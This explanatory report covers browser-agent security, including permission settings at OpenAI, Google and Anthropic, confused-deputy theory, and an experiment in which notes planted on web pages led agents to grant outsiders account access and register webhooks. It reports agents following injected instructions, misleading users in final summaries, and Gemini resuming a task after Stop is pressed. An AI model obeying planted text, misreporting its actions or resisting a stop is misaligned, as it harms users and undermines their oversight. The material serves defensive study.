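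OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, from April 2026, offers shorter sign-in sessions for OpenAI accounts, so that a compromised device or session exposes the account for less time. OpenAI can't shorten the sessions that a bank or a shop grants, but it could delete their cookies from the cloud browser sooner, as Google may do for Spark.

Atlas, the browser that OpenAI discontinued in August, had a simpler option. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and didn't log in to any account without specific approval. OpenAI said this reduced the risk of an attacker getting past its safeguards to reach the user's data or act in the user's name. A user of the cloud browser can get much the same effect by never signing it in to any account, but then it can't do most of the work that OpenAI added sign-in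 for.

OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet in a November entry. The wallet gives a dot a substitute payment credential in place of the user's card details. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a biometric check such as a face scan. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. At launch, OpenAI was rolling this out only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

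Wallet ties the user's approval to one purchase. Website sessions rarely work this way, because a site normally issues the same cookie whether the user wants to check a bill or close the account.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program that can go wrong in this way a confused deputy. It uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that target. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it let each user name the file where its output should go. A user could make the compiler overwrite the billing file by naming it as the output file, without breaking into the compiler or changing its permissions.

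*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies this idea to browser agents. The agent acts with the authority of the signed-in session, but the page it is reading can supply the target, such as a request to approve or an address to enter. The website then receives what looks like an ordinary request from the account holder.

Websites already have defences against two older attacks of this kind. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the user's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. Sites can stop this by checking that the request came from their own form. In clickjacking, a hostile page loads another site's real page in a disguised frame, so the user clicks a real button without realising it. Sites can prevent this by refusing to load inside such a frame. Neither defence stops a misled browser agent, because the agent opens the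 real page in the normal way and submits the real form.

### An experiment with access grants

Hossen measured how often a planted note would lead an agent to give an outsider lasting access to an account. The attack is particularly serious because the outsider keeps that access after the agent has finished and the user has cleared its cookies.

In the consent scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps for a support team. The attacker has added a two-sentence note that presents an access review on another site as a step in the work. The review is a consent screen where an outside program requests access to the user's billing workspace. The user asked only for a summary, so any approval is unauthorised.

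The webhook scenario is less clear-cut. A webhook is a web address to which a service automatically sends data when something happens in an account. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide, and a note planted in the guide supplies an address on an outside server. Registering a webhook is a reasonable part of the setup work the user delegated, but the user never chose where the account's billing data would go.

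Hossen built the agents on browser-use, an open-source framework, and ran them in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents read pages as text, without screenshots, and could take at most 12 steps. One server on a local machine simulated every website, using different host names so that the browser would treat them as separate origins. It recorded each approval and registration but issued no real tokens and sent no data to the webhook addresses.

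| Condition | Runs | Runs in which the agent sent the request | Runs in which the action went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Planted note, written policy for the model | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Planted note, check at the service | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless note in its place | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| User's task names the action, check at the service | 73 | 73 | 73 |

Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action every time, giving 53 approvals and registering 20 webhooks. In all 53 approvals, the consent page displayed an identifier containing the word "privileged". In ten of those runs, the page also asked the reader to review the details before approving, but the agents still approved.

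The 92 runs with a harmless note suggest that the agents did not do this spontaneously, although the comparison is weaker than it looks from the totals. In the consent scenario, the harmless page had no link to the access review, so the agent had little opportunity to approve anything. The 20 harmless webhook runs are better evidence, because the link to the settings page was still there and the agents registered nothing. Only 19 of the 92 runs took place without the check at the service, but this matters less because the check acts only on requests that arrive, and none did.

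Hossen also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written policy stating that page text was untrusted and that only the user's original task could authorise an approval or grant. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, and one of ten legitimate approvals did not go through. On another version of the pages, which labelled the parties' roles and used standard OAuth wording, only one of ten attacks succeeded under the same policy.

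Ten runs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the seven successes is about 35% to 93%, which overlaps with the interval for the single success on the labelled pages. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with tests that label planted notes as untrusted, because a real attacker has no reason to do so.

### A check at the receiving service

The defence that worked changed the website and left the model and its instructions as they were. Before the agent starts, the server receives what Hossen calls an authority envelope, a list of the exact approvals or registrations that the user's task authorises. For a consent grant, the envelope names the outside program and the account. For a webhook, it contains the exact address. A request for a summary authorises no grants, so its envelope is empty. When the agent submits an approval or a registration, the server compares it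 with the envelope and rejects anything that does not match. Web pages can still influence the agent's request, but they can't change the envelope, because the server has it before the agent opens a page.

In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents followed the planted note as before, and the server rejected the request. Some agents tried again, so the server rejected 103 requests in total. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the approval or the webhook address, and all of these went through. These runs served as controls, since a server that rejected everything would also have stopped all 70 attacks.

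The perfect result against the attacks was expected, because the server is designed to reject every request when the envelope is empty. The runs also showed that the agents kept sending unauthorised requests for the server to block. Hossen ran a more demanding test in which the task authorised access to an archive workspace but the page requested access to the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong workspace in all five runs, and the server rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and submitted nothing in all eight of its runs.

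The check did not stop the planted note from affecting the agent's report to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server blocked, the final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. In two more, it wrongly stated that the agent had approved the access. None of the answers described the note's instruction as outside the task. A user who trusts such a report might open the consent page and click the button themselves, which would give the attacker access. Hossen therefore recommends that the user learn of the service's decision directly and not through the agent's summary.

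The result of 73 out of 73 does not measure how often ChatGPT or Gemini would fail. Hossen's agents acted without asking a person to confirm, while OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask before it makes an account commitment, which could include a grant of this kind. The test server had no login step and, unlike some real services, did not ask for the password again before an approval. Other services require an administrator's consent for sensitive access.

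The main experiment also used only one direct, visible note in each scenario. On the labelled pages without a defence, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the access in four of ten runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all ten. When Hossen used a less direct and less prominent note, GPT-5.4 never approved the access and Haiku approved it four times. The June runs came before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, so they provide no direct evidence about that model.

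The service-side check would be difficult to use in a commercial product. Hossen's software could derive an envelope from only two forms of authorised request and treated every other task as authorising nothing. A commercial product would have to interpret whatever the user typed, and its mistakes would either block actions the user wanted or allow actions the user did not want. Vague requests would cause problems even if the software interpreted them perfectly. If the user asks the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, the check rejects the webhook address in the guide even when it is legitimate, and the user has to repeat the request with the address included.

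The check also compared the requested scope with the server's own record, not with the user's task. Each request in the test had one fixed scope, but a real outside program chooses what to ask for, so an envelope would need to limit the scope too. The protection covers only the forms where a service has installed it, so a planted note can direct the agent to any other page on the site that offers similar access.

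The largest obstacle is that the website must recognise that an agent is operating the session and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot influence. Hossen could pass the envelope directly to the test server, but an insurer or a courier would need to agree on a channel with each agent provider or adopt a common standard. A company that runs agents on its own applications has an easier task because it controls both ends, as Anthropic did when it repaired Cowork's proxy.

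Webhooks may be easier to protect than consent grants without the website's help. The request contains the whole address, so a proxy or the agent's own browser could compare that address with the user's task before sending the request. For a consent grant, the service has to make the comparison itself, because the details of the pending request are in its own records.

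## How permissions for websites, tools and actions combine

Hossen's check needs each website to cooperate, so for now most of the limits on a signed-in agent come from its provider's settings. There are three kinds. A site permission determines which websites the agent may open. A tool permission determines when the agent may read from or act through a connected app, such as the user's email, without asking. An action confirmation is a request for approval immediately before one consequential step, such as a payment.

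Permissions for websites, tools and actions are independent, which is easy to forget because the menus look alike. ChatGPT has an "Always ask" option in both its site menu and its tool menu, and selecting it in one does not change the other. Approving a site also does not approve the agent's actions there, as Notebookcheck pointed out when OpenAI added sign-in.

### Which websites the agent may open

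OpenAI's cloud browser has three general settings for site access. OpenAI described them as follows in about October 2026:

- "Always ask" is the default. ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new website.
- "Auto approve" leaves the decision to ChatGPT, which reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe.
- "Always allow" lets ChatGPT open every website. OpenAI advises against it.

The user can also allow or block a single site, and that choice overrides the general setting. For example, someone on "Always allow" can block their bank's site, and someone on "Always ask" can allow the site of a courier they use every week.

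"Auto approve" is probably a sensible compromise for many people, but the only check OpenAI describes is a review of the website's address. That may expose a fake bank with a misspelt name, but it is much less useful for detecting something malicious that somebody has posted on a genuine site.

### Which apps it may use without asking

Connected apps have a separate menu with four options. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed them in late August 2026, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* listed the same four in early December.

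| Option | Reading from the app | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Usually does not ask | Does not ask | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Does not ask | Does not ask, with some exceptions |

A user who picks "Allow low-risk actions" can't tell in advance exactly what they have allowed, because OpenAI doesn't list which actions are low-risk. It does give examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending a message, changing who can see a file, making a purchase, and sharing health or identity information. The examples also include creating or editing a file, which is much of what people do at work.

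"Allow all actions" has exceptions too. Some plugins let a user trade shares or other assets from within ChatGPT. OpenAI requires the user to confirm each trade separately, in a form that the financial company controls, even if the user has a saved permission. ChatGPT's safety protections can also block a sensitive action without offering the user a choice.

All four options control only when ChatGPT asks for approval. They don't change what the app can reach, which depends on the access the user granted when connecting it. If a user switches their email from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", the agent interrupts more often but is still connected to the whole mailbox.

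OpenAI renamed the options over the summer. In July, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of its guide for administrators, still had the old names: "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". Both sets of names seem to describe the same four levels, but the old ones described what ChatGPT would ask about, while most of the new ones describe what it may do without asking.

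OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) gave "Important actions" as the default on 8 June for workspaces, the shared accounts in which an employer or a university manages its members. Under that setting, ChatGPT read from apps automatically but asked before actions that might have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI does not state the default for personal accounts.

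Both of OpenAI's later pages add that "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting, at any level, replaces it. This suggests that it is the default for personal accounts, as it is for workspaces, but it could also just mean that narrower settings take priority. If it is the default, ChatGPT asks a new user before it opens a courier's public website but not before it searches their mailbox.

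### Which setting overrides which

A tool permission can cover everything in an account or a single connection.

| Scope | Who sets it | What it covers | Is "Allow all actions" available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide | The user of a personal account | Every connected app without a setting of its own | Not in the standard menu |
| Workspace-wide | An administrator | Every app in the workspace without a setting of its own | Not in the standard menu |
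| One app | The user or an administrator | That app | Sometimes |
| One connected account | The user | One mailbox, for example, where the user has connected two | Sometimes |

A narrower setting generally overrides a broader one. A user who has connected a work mailbox and a private one can have ChatGPT ask for permission in the first and read freely in the second, and can later reset either to its inherited setting. An administrator can likewise give one app a different permission from the rest of the workspace. However, a member's settings cannot override a workspace restriction.

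The standard account-wide menu omits "Allow all actions", so a user has to switch off tool approvals app by app. This extra effort is useful, though OpenAI notes that existing workspace policies can differ from the standard menu. Websites have no equivalent restriction, and choosing "Always allow" once covers the entire web. Perhaps OpenAI thinks this is less dangerous because opening a site doesn't authorise any action on it.

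Users can also change a permission without opening the settings. When ChatGPT needs approval to use an app, it shows a card that describes the proposed action. The user can refuse or allow that one action, and may also be able to allow future low-risk actions in the same connected account or choose "Always allow", which stops repeated prompts for supported actions in that account. A user who is eager to get on with a task can therefore turn a decision about one email into a standing rule for the mailbox. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need an additional safety review.

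### When the agent asks before an action

Administrators at OpenAI's customers can enable a connected app's read actions and leave its write actions off, because each action has a name that the provider's software can use to tell them apart. In a browser, the agent clicks and types, and a click that confirms a booking looks much like one that opens a menu. The effect of a click has to be inferred from the page, so browser agents need action confirmations as well as a list of permitted tools.

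According to OpenAI, ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before it does something that could be hard to reverse or that commits the user to something in the real world, whether the commitment is financial, legal or to do with an account. Payments and booking confirmations both count. Allowing the website doesn't remove this step.

Google mostly uses the type of action to define when Spark should ask the user. It designed Spark to ask before sending a communication, changing the user's data, making a purchase, submitting a web form or using "Sign in with Google". That list is easier to apply, since software can usually recognise a form more easily than a legal commitment. It should also make Spark ask about more harmless actions. Both companies describe intended behaviour, and an agent may still fail to ask.

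A takeover goes further than a confirmation because the user carries out the step. Spark may pause and hand the browser to the user for passwords or payment details. When Gemini works in the user's own Chrome, the user may also have to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. ChatGPT prompts the user to take over when it gets stuck, and OpenAI warns that the user must complete the last step of some tasks.

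Takeover has a clear advantage over approving requests in the chat because the user sees the page itself. In the chat, the user may see only the agent's description of the page, and Hossen's agents gave misleading descriptions after an attack. The disadvantage of takeover is that someone has to be present.

ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025 with a "watch mode" inherited from Operator. When the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent then paused if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. OpenAI intended this to make the user supervise, so the pause depended on whether the user was watching, not on what the agent was about to do.

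OpenAI described watch mode as covering the visual browser, so it did not cover mail that the agent read through a connector. It also suits the current cloud browser poorly, because people buy that browser to work while they do something else. OpenAI does not list watch mode among the current controls.

Some tasks start automatically when something happens in an app, such as a new email arriving. If such a task reaches an action that needs approval, it waits until the user reviews it. A strict setting is therefore more likely to cause long delays here than in an ordinary conversation, because the user may be asleep when the request arrives. With dots, OpenAI has users define what the agent may do on its own.

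### How Gemini Spark and Claude in Chrome differ

In Spark, Gemini chooses the sites for each task and the user reviews the plan. Google doesn't describe a choice of permission levels for individual sites. In Chrome, Google asks once for permission to connect the browser to Spark, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. So the user approves each task, while a ChatGPT user would approve a website. The advantage is that approval for a restaurant booking doesn't remain in force for later tasks, but the user has to judge the whole plan before the agent has seen any of the pages.

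Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is a browser extension. It works in the user's own Chrome and not in a cloud browser, so it starts with whatever accounts the user has signed in to. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which is undated, describes three modes:

- In "Manual", Claude asks before each action. In the older version of the side panel, it instead presents a plan with a list of websites, and after approval works within that plan.
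- In "Auto", Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe, and either finds another way or asks. After repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step.
- In "Skip", Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

"Auto" is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork. Anthropic says "Auto" uses more of the subscriber's allowance than the other modes because of the extra checking.

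Users can also give Claude permanent permission for a website. Allowing a site in ChatGPT lets the agent open it, while "Always allow actions on this site" in Claude also lets the agent act on it repeatedly without asking each time. Claude still needs approval for what Anthropic calls protected actions: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorisations. Hossen's agents approved this last kind of action for an attacker.

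The guide is less clear about which permission requirements still apply in "Skip" mode. Anthropic lists three actions that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Downloads are not on that list, although Claude is not allowed to download from untrusted sources in any mode.

Anthropic also prohibits some actions outright, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting data. This makes Claude in Chrome less useful for shopping than its rivals, but it prevents users from approving a purchase in a hurry. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from following instructions in emails or web content. Software could in principle enforce a ban on emptying the trash, but the ban on following these instructions works only if Claude recognises that they come from someone other than the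 user. Prompt injection succeeds when Claude fails to recognise this.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini Spark | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | OpenAI's cloud | Google's cloud or the user's Chrome | The user's Chrome |
| Approval of websites | By site, or one setting for all sites | By task; Gemini chooses the sites | By plan, by action or by site, depending on mode and panel |
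| Purchases | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation; may hand over for payment details | Prohibited |
| Granting access to an outside program | Should ask, as an account commitment | Not on Google's list by name | Always asks |

### What an administrator can change

In a company workspace, a member's own settings are the last of several layers. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, from about early November 2026, separates three of them. Role access determines who may use an app. Action controls determine what the app can do, such as read but not write. Permissions determine when ChatGPT asks for approval. An administrator who wants nobody to send email through ChatGPT should turn off the sending action, because an employee can still approve it under a strict permission.

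Apps also gain new actions over time. Where an app supports it, administrators can automatically enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. Choosing none doesn't affect actions that are already on.

The main control for the cloud browser is a broader, role-level permission. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, from about 1 December, administrators can grant "Work Cloud" and "Work Local" separately to each role. A member with only the local permission can't start cloud tasks. Since 23 July, Work has been on by default for Enterprise and Edu members unless an owner or administrator turns it off.

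Since August, OpenAI has combined a member's ordinary roles additively, so a member has a permission if any of their roles grants it. Setting a permission to "Off" in one role doesn't block access granted by another. If an administrator creates a restricted role for trainees and gives it to someone who also has a more permissive role, that person keeps all the access the more permissive role grants.

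Rules about websites work the opposite way. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, from about mid-November, says that when several rules match a site, a block beats an allowance. But policies run from top to bottom, and a policy with the option "Stops after match" causes ChatGPT to skip everything below it, including the workspace's general restrictions. Administrators can also control uploads and downloads site by site, and set whether a member's approval lasts for one response or the whole conversation.

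These site rules cover the browser in OpenAI's desktop app and the Chrome extension. OpenAI does not mention the cloud browser when describing them, so a block that an administrator sets for the desktop may not apply in the cloud.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the same allowlist and blocklist apply to both the Chrome extension and the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner, but Claude's tools don't work on it. Most companies probably want this arrangement, since it lets employees use a site that the agent can't.

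Some settings are separate from the permissions for websites, tools and actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and outside services, including live web access. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In July, OpenAI began letting parents turn off the cloud browser for a linked teenager's account.

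### Tracking a parcel under every setting

In the parcel task, the user asks where a package is. They have already connected an email account but have never used the cloud browser on the courier's website, which needs no sign-in. The table compares three combinations of settings. The narrowest is "Always ask" in both menus. The middle one is "Auto approve" for websites and "Allow low-risk actions" for email. The broadest is "Always allow" for websites and "Allow all actions" for that mailbox, if ChatGPT offers that option there. The last two rows cover things the user might ask for next.

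| Step | Narrowest | Middle | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and read the dispatch email | Asks | Usually does not ask | Does not ask |
| Open the courier's website | Asks | Asks only if the address seems unsafe | Does not ask |
| Enter the tracking number | Does not ask | Does not ask | Does not ask |
| Book and pay for a new delivery slot | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Email the seller through the connected app | Asks | Probably asks, or refuses | Does not ask |

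For the dispatch email, "Allow read actions" would give the same result as the middle column. ChatGPT would certainly ask before writing to the seller.

For the plain request, the user answers at least two questions under the narrowest settings and none under the broadest. There may be more questions if ChatGPT needs separate approvals to search the mailbox and open the message, or if the courier passes the parcel to a local partner, whose website would also need approval. Even then, the broad settings save perhaps a minute on this task, and the permissions they grant apply to every other task too.

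The difference matters more if the dispatch email is fake. Scammers often send false delivery notices that link to an imitation of a courier's site. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT has to ask about the unfamiliar address, and a careful user may notice that it is wrong. Under "Auto approve", the user relies on ChatGPT to notice. Under "Always allow", the imitation site opens without a question, and the remaining protection is whatever the model and OpenAI's other safeguards provide, plus a confirmation if the page requests payment.

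In the last row of the table, the connected app's permission determines whether ChatGPT may email the seller without asking. That permission doesn't apply if the agent writes the same email on the mail provider's website in the cloud browser. The action confirmation applies instead, and ChatGPT should ask if it considers sending the message hard to reverse. A user who chose "Allow all actions" for the app may therefore still be asked, and a user who chose "Always ask" is relying on the action confirmation instead of that setting.

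Spark would ask at different points. Google lists sending mail and changing data among the actions that need confirmation, but not reading, so Spark could search a connected Gmail account without asking. It might ask before entering the tracking number, since that usually means submitting a web form. Claude in Chrome could use the mailbox in a signed-in browser tab. In the newer panel's "Manual" mode, it could ask before each search, click and entry, unless the user chose "Allow all for this website" on both the mail site and the courier's. In "Auto" mode, it might not ask at all.

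The user can also find the tracking number themselves and paste it into the request, which is a narrower choice than any in the menus. ChatGPT then doesn't need to open the mailbox, though it still could because the app remains connected.

### An approved site with strangers' content

A user might approve a large online marketplace so that the agent can check an order. Even if the marketplace is honest, its pages contain reviews, product descriptions and messages from sellers, and anyone who writes this content could plant an instruction in it. The site permission applies equally to all of this content.

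Permission to use a marketplace's order page usually also covers its reviews, because these permissions apply to sites rather than pages. On the desktop, OpenAI has administrators enter an origin. For the cloud browser, users allow or block "individual websites". An origin rule could separate the order page from the reviews if the marketplace gave each seller a different host name, as some blogging services do for their writers, but most large sites put everyone under one host name.

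Anthropic tells users to grant permanent permission only to sites they completely trust, and warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site after such a grant. This advice is reasonable for a company's internal accounting system, which only employees can write to. It is hard to follow for a marketplace, forum or webmail service, where trusting the operator doesn't mean trusting everyone who can post there.

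The other permissions may still help. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to look something up in the user's email and post it in a public comment. If the email app is set to "Always ask", the user is asked about the mailbox during a task unrelated to email, which should look odd. With "Allow read actions", the agent reads the email without asking, and the first thing the user might see is a request to approve the comment. Google's list covers that step because it includes sending communications and submitting forms. ChatGPT would request approval only if the model judged the comment hard to reverse.

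On the desktop, OpenAI lets administrators allow a website but block uploads to it. This would stop the agent from attaching a file to a message to a seller, but not from copying the file's contents into the message box.

### A blocked site and a connected app

Suppose a user wants to keep ChatGPT out of their email and blocks the mail provider's website in the cloud browser's settings. The email app is still connected, with permission to read. ChatGPT can't open the inbox as a web page, but it can search the same inbox through the app without bypassing any restriction. OpenAI lets ChatGPT choose between the app and the browser.

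Conversely, as with Google's older Gemini Agent, leaving an app disconnected doesn't keep Gemini in Chrome off the matching website, according to Google. If the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel while Spark is browsing, Gemini tries to continue the task, possibly in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press the separate "Stop" in Spark's text box.

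Where OpenAI has enabled the controls, an Enterprise administrator can block a shared drive in the Google Drive app, or exclude emails with a particular confidentiality label. OpenAI describes these as restrictions on content that ChatGPT reaches through the live app. That description doesn't suggest that the block also applies when an employee signs the cloud browser in to Google Drive's website. The administrator may need to withhold cloud tasks from the employee's role, or restrict the employee's access at Google.

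Until the autumn, ChatGPT could also search synchronised copies of some workspaces' files. OpenAI cautioned in August that limits on an app's direct actions did not necessarily restrict information from these copies. It retired the last of the administrator-managed connections that used them on 16 October, so administrators no longer need to check them.

A user who wants to keep the agent out of a service has to block the service's website, disconnect its app and clear any session that the cloud browser has saved. Changing the app's permission to "Always ask" does not replace disconnecting it. If the service is a bank that emails its statements, the agent can still read them in the user's mailbox.

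## The case for and against broad default permissions

Few people will block a website, disconnect an app and clear a saved session for every service they want to protect. In practice, an agent's reach depends mostly on the defaults its provider chose, and on whatever the user once changed for the whole account. The argument against making those settings broad goes like this:

1. The agent reads content that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming email.
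2. The model's defences against instructions in that content sometimes fail.
3. An account-wide permission gives the agent the same access for every task, whether or not the task needs it.
4. So a planted instruction in any task, however small, can reach everything the account permits.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment. The agent needs only the user's calendar and the dentist's booking site. But the user has connected five apps, including the calendar, and the cloud browser has saved sessions on forty websites, including the dentist's. The user has also told the agent to use all of them without asking. If an instruction planted on the booking site misleads the agent, the blast radius (the most damage the agent could do with its access) includes four apps and thirty-nine websites that the task doesn't require.

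As a rough illustration, suppose the user's bank is one of the forty sites, 2 of the user's next 100 tasks involve it, and the agent follows a planted instruction in one task out of 10,000. If the agent can reach the bank only when a task requires it, the chance that a planted instruction reaches the bank during those 100 tasks is about 0.02%. With account-wide access, it is about 1%, or fifty times as high. The ratio holds for any low failure rate, but it assumes that all tasks are equally risky. This assumption probably understates the difference, since a bank's own pages contain less text from strangers than most of the web.

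A provider can accept every step of this argument and still prefer broad defaults, if failures are rare enough or some other check stops the harm. Anthropic describes an agent's risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage a failure could do. It says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown with the agents' access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company would have rejected that a year earlier but now considers the productivity gain worth the risk.

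### Strangers' content and a way out

Some tasks, such as adding up figures in the user's own spreadsheet, involve no content from strangers. These tasks are rarer than they seem, because anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and other people also send calendar invitations and share documents. Using a connected app instead of the browser doesn't keep strangers' content out. Anthropic points out that a connector to the code-hosting service GitHub can pass every malware check and still deliver a file containing a planted instruction.

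*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email app can supply all three by itself. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three at once, because no vendor can protect them from every combination. Willison has since collected cases involving products from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and others in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

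Narrow permissions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. An agent booking a dental appointment with access only to the calendar and the booking site still has private data (the calendar), content from strangers (anything posted on the site) and a way to send data out (the booking form). An attacker could learn when the user is away from home, but could not get the user's tax return. Account-wide access combines all three capabilities in every task and also exposes everything else the user has connected.

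Users may not know what broad default permissions include. Willison (2026) called ChatGPT Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product" in August, and news.baeke.info (2026) reports that he had to ask the agent for a list of its 223 tools.

Willison thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by limiting outgoing requests with fixed rules that no model evaluates. Willison praised the design in June 2026, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was not for everyone, but was worth the lost functionality for people at elevated risk. His position is a reasonable defence of broad defaults, because most people are not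 targets and would lose features every day to prevent something that will probably never happen to them.

Copying a planted instruction takes almost no effort, so attackers don't have to choose their targets. If a defence fails once in a thousand attempts and an attacker emails 100,000 people whose agents read their mail, about a hundred accounts are compromised, and most of those people had no reason to expect to be targeted. This is why Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, although 95% would be excellent against accidents.

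Removing the outward channel also does nothing to prevent destruction, for which a stranger's text and permission to delete are enough.

Providers can reply that the model's defences have improved greatly since 2025. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, no attack succeeded against its latest models when they ran with an automatic reviewer. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic is more cautious in its engineering articles, where it says that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

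### Access that does not depend on the task

Broad permission does not have to lead to broad use. Google restricts Spark to websites and actions relevant to the task, which would keep the agent's access narrow even under an account-wide grant if software outside the model set the list before the agent opened any page. If the model judges relevance as it works, text that misleads it about the task can also mislead it about relevance. Google does not explain on its help page how it enforces the restriction, so users can't tell how far it reduces the risks of a broad grant.

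A standing permission can also come to cover more actions after the user gives it. Anthropic notes that whoever runs a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time after the user approves it. A permission given in March for a whole category of actions may therefore cover actions in September that did not exist when the user decided.

Engineers end up with overly broad defaults too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a toolkit for quickly deploying agents on Amazon's AgentCore. The toolkit automatically created a role for each new agent, with privileges that extended beyond the agent's own resources to others across the developer's AWS account. Someone who took over one agent could read other agents' memory, download their software and run them. One of the broad permissions also gave access to information that an attacker needed to exploit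 another, so a reviewer who considered each permission separately would have underestimated the risk.

Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles did not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. Unit 42 reports no change to the roles.

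The researchers showed what an attacker could do but not that anyone had done it, and their employer sells software that finds excessive permissions. AWS's position is also defensible, since a toolkit meant to get developers started quickly has to work on the first try. But the warning only helps developers who read it and then write a narrower role, which someone using ChatGPT or Spark to book a dentist appointment can't do.

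### Whether broad read-only access is safe

One compromise is to let the agent read everything but make it ask before it changes anything. This removes a lot of risk, since a read-only agent can't empty a mailbox or write to an employer. Anthropic makes the same point about databases, saying that a company can deploy a read-only agent far more widely than one that writes to its live systems.

An attacker can still steal data through an agent that only has permission to read, as long as the agent has some way to pass on what it reads. A browser provides one, because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. To prevent this, Claude's ordinary chat product limited the web addresses that Claude could open. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a gap in this restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer, although Claude had no tool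 for sending messages. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

A provider can also misjudge which actions are harmless. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because such messages seemed safe. Researchers found that the agent could write a message that leaked data to an outside server when the user opened it. The leaked data could include links for downloading the user's files.

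The safety of read-only access depends on the agent's other permissions. If the dental agent has read-only access to the user's email but can fill in any form on the web, it can be misled into copying a private message into the booking site's comment box. Agents may also disclose information as part of their normal service. Google warns that Spark may share names, contact details, files and other information from connected apps with the websites it uses.

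Theft is also harder to reverse than many kinds of damage. The user may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back a medical record that an attacker has read. A stolen password-reset code also lets the attacker do damage in another account. Broad read-only access is reasonable for a closed agent that has no route to the outside, but a browser agent has many.

### Whether asking before serious actions is enough

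OpenAI and Google rely heavily on having the agent ask before it does something consequential. In OpenAI's July 2025 evaluation, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. This was no improvement on the earlier Operator, which scored 90.8% with one model and 92.1% with another. OpenAI said 91% was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

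The agent did much better on critical actions. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes (such as changing who can see a document), and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. These results are for a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

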